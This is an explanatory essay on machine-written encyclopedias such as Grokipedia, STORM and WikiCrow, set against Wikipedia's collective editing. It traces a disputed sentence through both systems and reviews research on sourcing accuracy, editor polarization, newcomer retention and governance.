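# Machine-written encyclopedias and the governance of shared factual knowledge

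## How Wikipedia and machine-written encyclopedias are made

An encyclopedia is a collection of articles that summarize what other people have already published. The largest is Wikipedia, which began in 2001 and has more than seven million articles in English alone. Volunteers write it by adding text, undoing each other's changes and arguing about the result in public under shared rules, a method called collective editing. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

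Since 2025 Wikipedia has had a new kind of rival, the machine-written reference work. A language model, which is a program that has learned from a huge quantity of text to produce more of it, drafts an encyclopedia or summary, and a company publishes it without a person approving each article. The best documented is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 and runs on its Grok models. Far more people see another kind, the paragraph that Google or a chatbot writes in answer to a question.

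Whoever writes reference works has a lot of influence over what most people consider settled, so the argument about these systems is about control as much as accuracy. Much of it is about who can add a sentence to an article and who can remove it. Following one disputed sentence through both systems helps show how this works.

### A disputed sentence on Wikipedia

Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, at the time of the 2020 American election. A claim later spread that her team had censored 22 million tweets during that election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta calls the claim a fabrication and traces it to the Twitter Files, a series of reports that journalists wrote from Twitter's internal documents. She is a party to the dispute, and an encyclopedia cannot simply take her word for it, or her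 accusers' word.

Suppose somebody adds the sentence to her Wikipedia biography, which takes about a minute. Anyone can edit most articles, and the new sentence reaches readers as soon as the editor saves it. Every article has a public revision history that keeps the old versions and lists each change with its time and the account behind it. Any reader can compare two versions side by side.

The sentence must now be verifiable, meaning that it can be attributed to a published, reliable source. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, anything that editors have challenged or are likely to challenge "must include an inline citation to a reliable source that directly supports" it. The rules are stricter for living people, and editors must remove contentious material at once if its source is missing or poor. So a second editor, perhaps one who keeps the biography on a watchlist, removes the sentence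 by restoring an earlier version of the article, which is called a revert.

The first editor can put the sentence back, but she must then cite a source for it, even if she thinks the other editor is wrong. Say she cites Mike Benz, a commentator who has spread the claim. Under Wikipedia's page on verifiability challenges, she needs only one source that she herself believes is acceptable. An editor who disagrees can look for a better source, or raise the matter on the article's talk page (the discussion page that comes with every article) or on a central noticeboard about reliable sources, where editors with no interest in DiResta can give a view on Benz. Because the sentence is about a living person, it would normally stay out while they argue.

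Wikipedia also bans original research, which keeps out unpublished analysis. DiResta may know from her own work that the story is false, but she needs a published source, as her accusers do. The neutral point of view policy requires articles to represent significant published views fairly and in proportion. If newspapers had covered the accusation widely, the biography would probably report it as an accusation, name who made it, and include the rebuttal.

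These rules test whether a claim can be attributed to a source, not whether it is true. If a respected newspaper had printed the 22 million figure as fact and nobody had yet corrected it, the sentence could have stayed. It could also stay for a long time on a page that nobody watches.

When editors keep undoing each other's changes, administrators can step in. Administrators are volunteers whom other editors have approved after a public discussion. They have extra tools, mainly the power to lock or delete pages and block accounts, but no special authority over what an article says.

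Wikipedia also uses a great deal of automation. Bots, programs that edit without a person at the keyboard, made 2 to 4 percent of edits to English Wikipedia in 2006 and about 16 percent by 2009, according to Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*. Most of them do narrow jobs that volunteers defined in advance, such as undoing vandalism or maintaining links. A vandalism bot will catch a page filled with obscenities, but it is unlikely to catch the tweets sentence, which is grammatical, on topic and footnoted. *Epistemic Substitution* therefore distinguishes Wikipedia from its new rivals by how far the machine composes the claims and picks the sources, rather than by whether automation is present.

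### The same sentence in a machine-written work

A company that wants a model to write an encyclopedia builds a pipeline, a chain of programs that pass text to one another. Companies rarely publish the details, but the usual steps are well known.

The pipeline starts with a prompt, the written instructions given to the model along with the article's title. A prompt can set length and tone, and it can include rules about sources, such as to prefer official documents or treat a certain newspaper as unreliable. Wikipedia's editors settle such rules through long public debate, but in a pipeline one engineer can write one in an afternoon. The rule then applies to every article at once, and readers usually can't see it.

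In the next step, retrieval, a search program fetches documents on the topic and places extracts from them in the model's input. If forty websites carry the story about the tweets and three carry the rebuttal, the extracts will probably favor the story, unless the search ranking or the prompt corrects for the imbalance.

The model then drafts the article one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the prompt, the extracts and the text so far. This procedure does not distinguish statements based on an extract from statements that merely fit patterns in the training data, so a draft can contain hallucinations, which are statements or citations without support in any source.

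To catch them, a pipeline can send the draft and its sources to the same model or another one, with an instruction to flag anything the sources do not support. This can work quite well against invented dates and quotations. It does little against the tweets sentence, which passes the check because Benz did make the claim. Rejecting that sentence requires a judgement about Benz's reliability as a source, which in a pipeline has to come from the prompt or the model's training. If the draft passes the check, a program publishes it.

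How closely Grokipedia follows this outline is partly guesswork, because the technology site 404 Media found no version history in the launch edition and no account of how Grok had produced the articles. The fullest description comes from Musk. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), he said on a podcast on 31 October 2025 that he had asked xAI to have Grok go through Wikipedia's top million articles, research the rest of the public internet, fix mistakes and add context. Entries therefore carry the caption "fact-checked by Grok" and the number of weeks since the check. A few published pages have contained stray text to the effect that Wikipedia could not be cited, which looks like a leftover from drafting and suggests that the instructions included a rule about sources.

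The check evidently misses some errors. PolitiFact found that the entry on the Canadian singer Feist matched Wikipedia's except for a new line saying that her father had died in May 2021. The source cited for that line was a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs, so comparing the two dates would have been enough to catch the bad citation.

DiResta found the sentence about the tweets in Grokipedia's original entry about her, with Benz as the source. Grokipedia's approach to sources may have helped it get in, as an essay in the British magazine Prospect notes that the site accepts a person's self-published assertions as a valid primary source. Readers cannot revert an entry themselves. Registered users can propose changes through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. This affects what others in the debate call contestability, the ability of readers to see how an entry came to say what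 it says, dispute it and get it changed.

### Grokipedia from announcement to version 0.3

Musk had been attacking Wikipedia for some time before he built a rival, calling it woke and an "extension of mainstream media propaganda" (Paoli 2025, *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*). In September 2025 he shared a stage at a podcast conference with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who suggested publishing the knowledge that Grok had drawn from Wikipedia and elsewhere. Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reports that Musk promoted the project on X on 30 September as "a massive improvement over Wikipedia" and a necessary step towards understanding the universe, then delayed the launch, he said, "to do more work to purge out the propaganda". Others had already built encyclopedias to correct Wikipedia's politics, including the American Conservapedia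 and the Kremlin-friendly Ruwiki, but none had used a model to write the articles.

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 as version 0.1, with roughly 885,000 entries. The next day, Musk predicted that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, contrasts this prediction with the site's early errors. Exceeding Wikipedia's breadth by two orders of magnitude would require some 700 million articles.

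Grokipedia grew fast. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports downloading nearly the whole site, 883,858 articles, from 28 to 30 October. By early 2026 the count had passed 5.6 million, and by August the landing page showed more than six million, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Wikipedia's volunteers needed about nineteen years to reach six million articles in English. The article count somewhat overstates Grokipedia's reach, since readers concentrate on a small set of famous topics and millions of the minor pages have no recorded visits.

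Starting with version 0.2, released on 21 November 2025, Grok both judged suggested edits and wrote the approved ones into the text. Within a couple of months, Grok was also making most of the suggestions, so it was proposing and approving changes to its own articles. The encyclopedia underwent a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026.

The updates then stopped. DiResta and Robertson could find no entry that had changed after 24 April, and xAI gave no notice or explanation. The site stayed online, still showing its fact-check captions.

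Grokipedia resumed updating its entries in late September 2026. On 30 September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report, described Grok checking entries and working through readers' suggestions again. Version 0.3, released the same day, brought a new design with featured and most-read articles. There is little evidence of how thorough the updates were. *Slopopedia lurches back* (Camestros Felapton, 2026), a post on a personal blog hostile to the project, noted that the site now recorded deaths since April, such as that of the actor Sam Neill, and Andy Burnham's move from Mayor of Greater Manchester to prime minister. Errors were still common on less prominent pages.

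### Adapted articles and rewritten ones

Grokipedia contains two kinds of article, and readers can usually tell them apart by looking at the bottom of the page.

Some Grokipedia entries are adapted from Wikipedia articles, often nearly word for word, with a footer crediting Wikipedia. This is legal because Wikipedia's licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0, lets anyone copy, change and sell its text, provided that they give credit and release their version on the same terms. To this extent Grokipedia is a fork, a separate version that begins from a copy of another encyclopedia's text. The journalist Harrison, in *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, cites a Cornell Tech study that put the share of entries with such a footer at 56 percent soon after launch.

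The other articles, such as the one on Joseph Stalin, are Grok's own rewrites and have no such footer. They come under the X Community License, which permits reuse for research and non-commercial purposes and allows commercial reuse only within xAI's acceptable-use policy. xAI can therefore reuse Wikipedia's text, but Wikipedia cannot take in Grok's rewrites, because everything on Wikipedia has to be free for commercial use too. Wikipedia is what scholars call a knowledge commons, a body of knowledge that a community makes and maintains together and that anyone may use, whereas Grok's rewrites belong to the company, which licenses them to others.

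Mehdizadeh and colleagues, who collected articles in September 2026, observe that recent versions appear to rely less on Wikipedia's text than early ones did.

### Answers in place of articles

Grokipedia is small compared with the other form of machine-written reference, the answers that search engines and chatbots generate. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Google's AI Overview, the model-written answer that appears above the search links, had more than two billion monthly users by mid-2025, according to the company. Google also offers AI Mode, which replaces the ordinary page of results with a conversation with a model, and chatbots such as ChatGPT answer similar factual questions.

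A chatbot answers a question in much the same way as a model writes an encyclopedia article. It starts from the reader's question instead of a title, retrieves some web pages, and condenses them into a few sentences, typically with links. A Grokipedia entry has one address, where everyone finds the same text and an archive can preserve it, but a chatbot writes its answer for one person at one moment. Someone who asks the same question an hour later may get different wording or a different fact. If the sentence about the 22 million tweets appeared in such an answer, there would be no page to correct and no history to consult, and DiResta might never learn of it.

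AI answers and encyclopedias also draw on each other. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the search-data firm Ahrefs that counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, some seventy times as many, so AI systems still rely far more on the volunteers' text than on Grok's. This reliance worries Gildersleve (*Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*, 2025), who thinks the AI tools that "cannibalise" Wikipedia's content and audience are a more serious challenge to it than Grokipedia.

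### Three positions

People mostly hold one of three views on who should write and control reference works. Some would give this job to models, arguing that they cover more subjects, revise faster and need not share the biases of volunteers. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and for years one of its sharpest critics, found Grokipedia "somewhat passable" in its first days. Others want volunteer communities to keep writing, arguing that a claim's reliability depends on the people who can be asked to defend it and the public record of how they did. A third group would have volunteers use models for some of the work, under rules the community makes and with a person answerable for each change.

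They disagree on these questions:

- Are machine-written articles accurate, and do the sources they cite support them?
- Does a model remove political slant, or does it put a different slant in its place?
- Can a reader see what a model wrote and why, and get an error corrected?
- Who is legally responsible when an entry says something false about a person?
- Do AI answers draw away the readers from whom Wikipedia recruits its editors?
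- What happens to later models when they train on text that earlier models wrote?
- What follows if a single model supplies the facts that most people see first?

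## The case for letting models write reference works

People who want models to write encyclopedias usually begin by arguing that Wikipedia has too few volunteers to cover the world, and that a small group of insiders decides which sources those volunteers may use. A model can read more than any group of editors, revise an article as soon as the facts change, and apply one set of instructions to every topic. Musk, Sacks and Sanger have each publicly argued part of this case, and in 2024 two research groups tested whether a model could write a decent encyclopedia article.

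### The complaint against Wikipedia

Sacks made the charge most bluntly in September 2025, when he called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" on X and wrote that "an army of left-wing activists maintain the bios and fight reasonable corrections", according to The Hill's *Musk says xAI building ‘Grokipedia’ after criticizing Wikipedia*. He added that Wikipedia often comes first in Google's results and that AI companies trust it as training material, which spreads its slant beyond its own pages. The technology critic Molly White (2025) answered that no one is forcing AI companies to train on Wikipedia. That is true, but it doesn't address the search results, and a company that stopped using Wikipedia would have trouble finding a comparable source.

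Sanger makes the same charge in his review *Grokipedia*, written within two days of the launch. He objects that "bossy super-users" make decisions that Wikipedia then calls consensus, that Wikipedia bars most ordinary conservative outlets as sources even for what conservatives themselves think, and that 85 percent of its most powerful editors are anonymous. A model does not give readers a named person to argue with either, so his point about anonymity supports reforming Wikipedia, which he is also campaigning for, at least as well as it supports Grokipedia.

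The complaint about gaps is easier to check, and it holds up. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) found in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* that only 3,639 of the 19,255 human genes that code for proteins had a Wikipedia article that was more than a stub, the site's word for a short, unfinished entry. Sanger thinks specialists in any field with a large literature would report similar gaps. He blames Wikipedia's dislike of primary sources, such as original research papers, and guesses that the site would be about ten times larger if scholars could use them to document their subjects.

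Paoli reports that at a conference in September 2025, Musk described Grok reading a Wikipedia page, working out what is true, false or missing, and rewriting it to "correct the half truths and add the missing context". He gave more detail on the All-In podcast of 31 October (automatically transcribed in Speak's *Elon Musk*). He said that xAI had trained Grok hard in critical thinking, and that Grok breaks an argument into its basic assumptions, tests whether each is likely to be true and whether they contradict one another, and then checks that the conclusion probably follows.

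Musk also said that propaganda sometimes consists of facts that are technically true but give a wrong picture of a person or event, so deleting false statements is not enough. An encyclopedia can mislead this way while every sentence in it passes a fact check. It is less clear that training in logic solves the problem. Whether a biography should give a lawsuit one sentence or six is a question of proportion, and two people can answer it differently without either making an error in logic.

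A simpler argument is that models can read far more than people can. Musk wants Grok to read all of the roughly 100 million posts that appear on X each day and choose what to show people, which he said humans could never do. A model that can do that can presumably also reread an encyclopedia's sources every week. Sanger agrees that models can be "faster and more consistent than human beings". He sees Grokipedia as the next step in what Wikipedia started, since Wikipedia also put quantity ahead of quality when it broke with encyclopedias written by experts.

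One of the podcast's hosts told Musk that a Wikipedia biography slowly fills with material from people whom its subject has fired or beaten in business. His own Grokipedia entry was five or six times as long as his Wikipedia one and, he thought, much more accurate. But people are poor judges of their own biographies, and DiResta found a conspiracy theory in her Grokipedia entry. Another host asked whether the project needed a benchmark to measure how far a source strays from the truth. Musk replied that plenty of tests existed and that he had complete confidence Grokipedia would succeed. He expected people to read an article on a subject they knew well and judge for themselves.

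### Sanger reads about himself

Larry Sanger read the Grokipedia entry about himself, a subject on which he calls himself the world's undisputed leading expert, and gave it a C.

The entry was 5,901 words long, compared with 5,592 on Wikipedia, but much of it was repetition, including three summaries of his dissertation and two sections on his conversion to Christianity. Most of the mistakes were small, such as plausible but wrong inferences or long irrelevant passages, but some were worse. Grok's text included a fabricated claim that his family was only nominally religious, implied that his father's work as a seabird biologist had somehow made him an agnostic, and attributed his conversion to a love of intelligent design theory. It also described him as opposing the open editing that he himself brought to Wikipedia.

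That last error was probably not a hallucination, because Sanger says bad journalists had already printed it. He also traced several other mistakes to poor sources, and thinks Grokipedia lacks the judgment to discount a source when others contradict it. He suggests the pipeline should list uncertain points and send them as interview questions to people who would know. The idea is sensible, but it relies on people again for the hardest part of the job.

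The detail impressed him. He found that an encyclopedia free to use many kinds of sources gives a richer account than one that rules most of them out, and he considered a C grade for version 0.1 a significant victory. He still did not think it was clearly better than Wikipedia, and suggested that readers might use both.

Sanger also ran a small test of neutrality. He gave ChatGPT the introductions to both encyclopedias' articles on eleven contested topics and asked it to rate each from 1 (most neutral) to 5 (most biased). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1, with Grokipedia rated more neutral on eight topics and tied on three. Sanger warned that this was not a scientific study and that he had originally picked the topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias.

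Sanger's prompt is a bigger problem than the sample. It told ChatGPT to count an article as biased if it implied that one side of a prominent public dispute was correct. Wikipedia's introduction to alternative medicine therefore got a 5, partly because it calls the subject pseudoscience, a description most doctors would consider accurate. The same wording can be neutral under Wikipedia's own policy, which asks articles to present published views in proportion to their prominence.

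### How STORM writes an article

xAI has not published its pipeline, but a group at Stanford has published one in full. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe a system called STORM in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. Most of its effort goes into research before the writing starts, because a model that simply receives an instruction to ask questions about a topic tends to ask shallow ones.

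For an article on the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, STORM first has a model name related topics, then fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. The model uses these to propose up to five imaginary writers with different interests. One might be an event planner, who would ask about transport and the budget. STORM adds another writer to cover the basic facts.

Each writer then interviews an expert, with the model playing both parts. The writer asks a question, and the expert turns it into several web searches, discards pages that fail a filter based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, and answers from the rest. They continue with follow-up questions for up to five rounds, so six writers can ask up to thirty questions. Every page used in the answers goes into a shared pool of references.

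The interviews help the system find many more sources. It collected about 100 different sources on average, compared with 54 when Shao and colleagues left out the separate perspectives and 40 when they had the model write all its questions in advance, without reading any answers.

Next the model drafts an outline from memory, given only the title, and revises it using the interviews. For each section, STORM selects the references closest in meaning to the headings, and the model writes the section from them with citations. The model then makes another pass to delete repetition between the sections, which it wrote separately, and to add a summary at the top. Judging by the three accounts of Sanger's dissertation, Grokipedia's pipeline either had no such pass or did it badly.

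STORM relies heavily on the judgment of Wikipedia's volunteers. It uses their articles' tables of contents to find perspectives on a topic and their sourcing guideline to screen web pages. A system that replaced Wikipedia entirely would have to get both from somewhere else.

### What Wikipedia editors thought of it

Shao and colleagues chose topics whose Wikipedia articles volunteers had created or heavily edited after the models' training data ended, so the models could not simply recall the articles. They also kept the real article out of the search results. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors then assessed machine-written articles on twenty of these topics. For each topic, two editors compared STORM's article with one from a simpler system that searched the web, made an outline and wrote from it.

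The editors preferred STORM to the simpler system in 26 of 40 comparisons. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated its organization 4.0, against 3.25 for the simpler system, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). STORM's smaller leads in coverage and interest could have been due to chance. Both systems scored about 3.8 on verifiability, just below the score for "generally verified".

The editors found STORM's articles less informative than the real Wikipedia pages, though one thought STORM's articles had more depth. Seven of the ten editors complained of emotional or biased language. The article on the Hawaiian town of Lahaina contained the word "significant" 17 times. Shao and colleagues think most of this tone came from the web pages STORM retrieved, many of them promotional.

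The other common fault was connecting barely related things. An article on an Australian football final included a long digression on the rock band Kiss. In a separate check of citations, Shao and colleagues found an article that compared LK-99, a material some physicists had hoped was a room-temperature superconductor, with the video game *Battlefield 2042*. A small language model carried out that check, and about 85 percent of sentences passed. The failures were mostly faulty inferences and careless paraphrases. For instance, STORM wrote that the Crimean Bridge was completed in June 2020, but its source gave that as the date the bridge opened to freight trains, six months after the first passenger train had crossed.

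These errors are harder to catch than invented facts, since the facts may all be true and only the connection between them false. Even so, all ten editors said STORM would help them prepare to write, and eight said it would help them with an article on a new topic. Using a model this way is closer to the third position, in which volunteers use models, than to Musk's.

### WikiCrow and the gene articles

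The best early result for machine writing came from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that works on automating scientific discovery. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt funded its launch, according to The Signpost (2024), the Wikipedia community's newsletter. FutureHouse first used its WikiCrow system to draft articles for the 15,616 genes that had no Wikipedia article or only a stub. These drafts were less accurate on average than existing Wikipedia articles, as FutureHouse acknowledges in *PaperQA2*, so it rebuilt the system and tested it again.

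The new WikiCrow sends PaperQA2, a literature-search program, one request each about a gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, and has a general model write the overview. PaperQA2 searches scientific papers and has a model summarize the promising passages and score their relevance. It can also follow citations from a useful paper to others. The model then writes an answer from the best summaries, and is instructed to say it cannot answer if they are insufficient.

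Skarlinski and colleagues generated articles on 240 genes that already had full Wikipedia articles and drew statements at random from both versions. They put the citations into a uniform format to hide each statement's origin, and paid four expert researchers to check statements against the cited sources.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1,219 | 890 |
| Valid statements graded | 171 | 169 |
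| Cited source supports the statement | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited source does not support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

These figures measure whether the cited source supports a statement, so a true statement could fail. For example, graders marked a statement as unsupported if a Wikipedia editor had cited the front page of a database and the reader would have had to search it to confirm the claim. Skarlinski and colleagues later reviewed the failures and attributed 16 of Wikipedia's 42 and 10 of WikiCrow's 23 to citation problems of this sort. Another 26 Wikipedia statements contradicted their sources, stretched them or had no support in them, compared with 12 for WikiCrow.

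So for these genes the machine-written text was better supported. The comparison favored Wikipedia by leaving out the stubs, but it favored the machine in other ways. FutureHouse was testing its own system, on a subject where the sources are mostly scientific papers and few people have any reason to plant a falsehood. Grading isolated statements also does not measure what an article leaves out. The graders disagreed on 9 of the 40 statements that more than one of them marked.

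The case on cost is stronger. An article took about eight minutes and $4.48 to produce, so WikiCrow could cover all 15,616 neglected genes for roughly $70,000. FutureHouse went further and imagined "regenerating" all of Wikipedia with more recent information. Results on genes don't support that larger plan, because Wikipedia also has to cover wars, elections and living people.

Both systems are now old and wrote their articles with versions of GPT-4. Current models probably make fewer reasoning errors, though a better model that reads the same promotional web pages may still pick up their tone. A later benchmark, *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), compares STORM with other systems and allows it 30 references per section, more than its default, to put it on an equal footing. The benchmark grades research summaries automatically, so a high score would not show that experts trust the result more than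 Wikipedia. Work on Grokipedia bears more directly on Musk's claims, and includes an audit by Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, and several studies of Grokipedia's citations.

FutureHouse's founders have turned to larger aims. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) write that they once expected to need ten years to build agents that could do research even partly on their own, but that progress has been much faster.

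### What the case depends on

Machine-written reference works need good sources. WikiCrow drew on scientific papers, while STORM drew on the open web and its articles took on the web's tone. Grokipedia also uses the open web, and Tuquero found that its entry on the Adele song "Hello" cited several Instagram reels. Sanger thinks Musk will have to buy the rights to mine, quote and redistribute material from books and journals, and that these rights could be worth billions of dollars. FutureHouse had the same problem on a smaller scale, and PaperQA2 skipped papers whose full text it could not get.

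An encyclopedia with good sources still needs corrections. Even in WikiCrow's articles, about one statement in seven cited a source that did not support it. Sanger hoped that xAI would encourage the public to send in corrections and write software good enough to use them. A model can revise an encyclopedia faster than volunteers can, but only while its owner keeps it running, and Grokipedia went about five months in 2026 without updating its entries.

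The owner also has to leave the result alone, which is the hardest condition to meet. A single standard appeals to people who think factions bias Wikipedia article by article, but it also lets whoever writes it bias every article at once. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) makes this objection, describing neutrality on Grokipedia as whatever Musk says it is. DiResta compares the site to a parallel sports league with its own rulebook and scorekeepers. Musk's supporters could fairly reply that people wrote Wikipedia's rulebook too. But readers can look up Wikipedia's rules and the arguments behind them, while xAI has not published the instructions Grok follows when it writes Grokipedia.

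An open licence would limit the damage a bad owner could do, because people who distrusted xAI could copy the text and run their own version, as xAI did with Wikipedia's. Musk seemed to promise such a licence in September 2025, when, according to The Hill, he described Grokipedia as an open source repository "with no limits on use". But the licence xAI chose for Grok's rewrites limits commercial use.

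## The case for collective human editing

Even if xAI published every instruction it gives Grok, many of Wikipedia's defenders would still object to Grokipedia. They care about how a claim gets into an article and what happens to it afterwards. No reader can check seven million articles, so readers need a reason to trust the ones they haven't checked, and defenders say Wikipedia's procedure gives them one. People who disagree write the same article under the same rules, and each has a motive to look for the others' mistakes. Contested claims need a published source, so a reader who doubts one can check the source.

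In the dispute over DiResta's biography, for example, both sides need a source that a stranger would accept, but the system doesn't require either of them to be fair-minded.

Other companies rely on Wikipedia's articles. YouTube automatically links viewers of flat-Earth videos to Wikipedia's article on the subject, which *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) calls remarkable for a site that anyone can edit. The articles have mostly earned this trust. *How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia?* (Ren, Zhang and Kraut, 2023), a review of 217 studies of Wikipedia's editors, cites an earlier review that found Wikipedia comparable to many established sources in reliability and completeness, with exceptions such as health. Wikipedia covered science, music and geography better than philosophy, medicine and law.

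Readers can check Wikipedia's sources, but those sources often don't support the text. In FutureHouse's test on gene articles, the cited source supported only 61.5 percent of Wikipedia's statements. Readers who find a bad citation can fix or remove it themselves.

### The work behind an article

Settling disagreements takes a lot of work. Kittur, Suh and Pendleton (2007) found in *He says, she says* that as Wikipedia grew, a rising share of editors' work went into discussion, coordination and resolving disputes instead of into articles. Some of this work is probably wasted, since every extra editor is one more person to coordinate with.

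Defenders would say that this work makes the encyclopedia trustworthy. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research suggesting that a commons lasts when its members set boundaries, watch for abuse and enforce rules together. On Wikipedia, a fairly small core of very active volunteers does most of this.

Bots help with the easiest part of the work, which is removing vandalism. The best known, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning to spot it. By 2012 the bot was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds, according to *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012). It went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated these outages as a natural experiment to see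 how well Wikipedia coped without the bot.

While the bot was down, edits took almost twice as long to revert, and editors at first undid a smaller proportion of them. Those edits were eventually reverted, so people and other tools did take over the bot's work, but much more slowly. This is good evidence that humans were a backstop.

### Editors who disagree

If disagreement improves articles, politically mixed groups of editors should write better ones than like-minded groups. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) tested this on about 233,000 English articles about politics, social issues and science, using every edit up to December 2016.

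Shi and colleagues could not ask millions of editors about their politics, so they inferred it from what people edited. An editor who added text mainly to articles on American conservatism scored close to +1, and one who added mainly to articles on American liberalism scored close to −1. Those who did some of both, or very little of either, scored near 0. A group's polarization was the variance of its members' scores, which is high when the group includes people from both ends and low when everyone is moderate or on the same side. To measure quality, they used a Wikimedia program that sorts articles into six grades and gives the same grade as human graders 63 percent of the time.

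More polarized groups of editors had better articles on politics, social issues and science, even after adjusting for the article's length and its number of edits and editors. The effect was strongest in politics, where a one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6, compared with about 2 for social issues and science.

The politics number is so large because it describes a one-unit difference, which is the gap between a group whose members all score the same and a group split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A difference of that size goes with a modest improvement in the odds, about 12 percent in politics and 3 percent in the other two fields.

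Shi and colleagues also found that, on talk pages, the most polarized third of groups discussed a 5.6 percent narrower range of subjects than the least polarized third, but in 23.4 percent more varied language. Polarized groups also argued at greater length, made fewer toxic comments and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. In the researchers' survey, one editor described a fight over a page related to homosexuality and admitted that it had left the article "in a better state".

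The balance between opposing editors seems to matter as much as their disagreement. Survey respondents described lone editors who tried to correct an article that a like-minded group maintained, and these conflicts were more bitter and often ended in bans.

The study has two main weaknesses. Its political scores are rough, and they correlated with party identification at only 0.35 among the 28 Americans for whom Shi and colleagues could compare the two. Editors also choose what to work on, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that those who tolerate political opponents may differ from those who don't, in which case mixing editors at random might not help.

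### The editors who left

Collective editing depends on people volunteering to edit. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues studied whether the quality of newcomers had declined or Wikipedia had become worse at keeping them.

Researchers took 100 Wikipedia newcomers from every half-year between 2001 and 2011 and, with the help of volunteers from the site, graded each person's first edits without seeing the dates. From 2006 onward, about 80 percent of newcomers were trying to help, and that share hardly changed. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session tripled, from 6.1 to 18.2 percent, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent.

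Established editors had also begun to use tools that reject an edit with one click. By 2010, 40 percent of the well-meaning newcomers who were reverted had their edits rejected with one of these tools. When newcomers followed Wikipedia's advice to discuss a revert on the talk page, editors who had reverted by hand replied about 56 percent of the time in 2010, but users of Huggle, a program built for speed, replied only 7 percent of the time.

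The rules also became harder to change. Editors proposed 217 new policies in 2005 and adopted 27 of them, but in 2011 they proposed only 16. The defenses that kept vandalism down probably also drove away some of the people who would have maintained them. The evidence is correlational, and the tools' separate effect on well-meaning newcomers is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Defenders argue that the encyclopedia needs fewer people because most of the basic articles now exist. Halfaker and colleagues doubted this, since editors had rated only 0.36 percent of articles as "good". Defenders also argue that the remaining editors have taken on the extra work. There is better evidence for this in a September 2026 study by Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, who tracked English Wikipedia from January 2001 to July 2025. They measured how far activity had fallen since the peak around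 2007, separately for articles and for four kinds of pages where editors coordinate.

| Kind of page | Monthly edits | Monthly active editors |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | −55% | −69% |
| Discussion of articles | −45% | −75% |
| Messages between editors | −77% | −73% |
| Policies and project pages | −68% | −70% |
| Discussion of policies and projects | −78% | −78% |

Edits to article discussions have fallen the least, although the number of people taking part is down by three quarters. So a smaller group of editors still argues about what articles should contain. Newcomers have even become somewhat more active on article talk pages since early 2022.

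Participation in discussions of the rules has fallen the most, from a peak of 7 percent of active editors to 0.8 percent in June 2025. Editors also move between kinds of pages less than they used to, so a decision on a policy page may never reach the people who write articles. Reeves and colleagues warn that the departure of a few core contributors could disrupt much of the work. They found no lasting change in the balance between articles and coordination after ChatGPT appeared, so these trends are much older than AI answers, whatever effect those answers have on Wikipedia's readership.

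### Power in a few hands

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that as a voluntary organization grows, a small group of early members takes control and begins to serve its own interests. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the law using every edit from 2004 to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that let anyone start a wiki on almost any subject.

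The wikis mostly fit the law. As a wiki gained contributors, its odds of appointing new administrators fell by about a fifth for each log-unit increase, and existing administrators took on more of the administrative work. They also reverted more contributions from experienced members, which is more worrying because vandalism can't easily explain it.

Defenders can point out that these wikis were much smaller than English Wikipedia. In 95 percent of Shaw and Hill's observations, a wiki had fewer than about 800 registered contributors, while Ren and colleagues report that more than 1.1 million people had made over ten edits to English Wikipedia by 2023. Many of the Wikia communities also had little formal structure, and Shaw and Hill note that some stayed more democratic than others.

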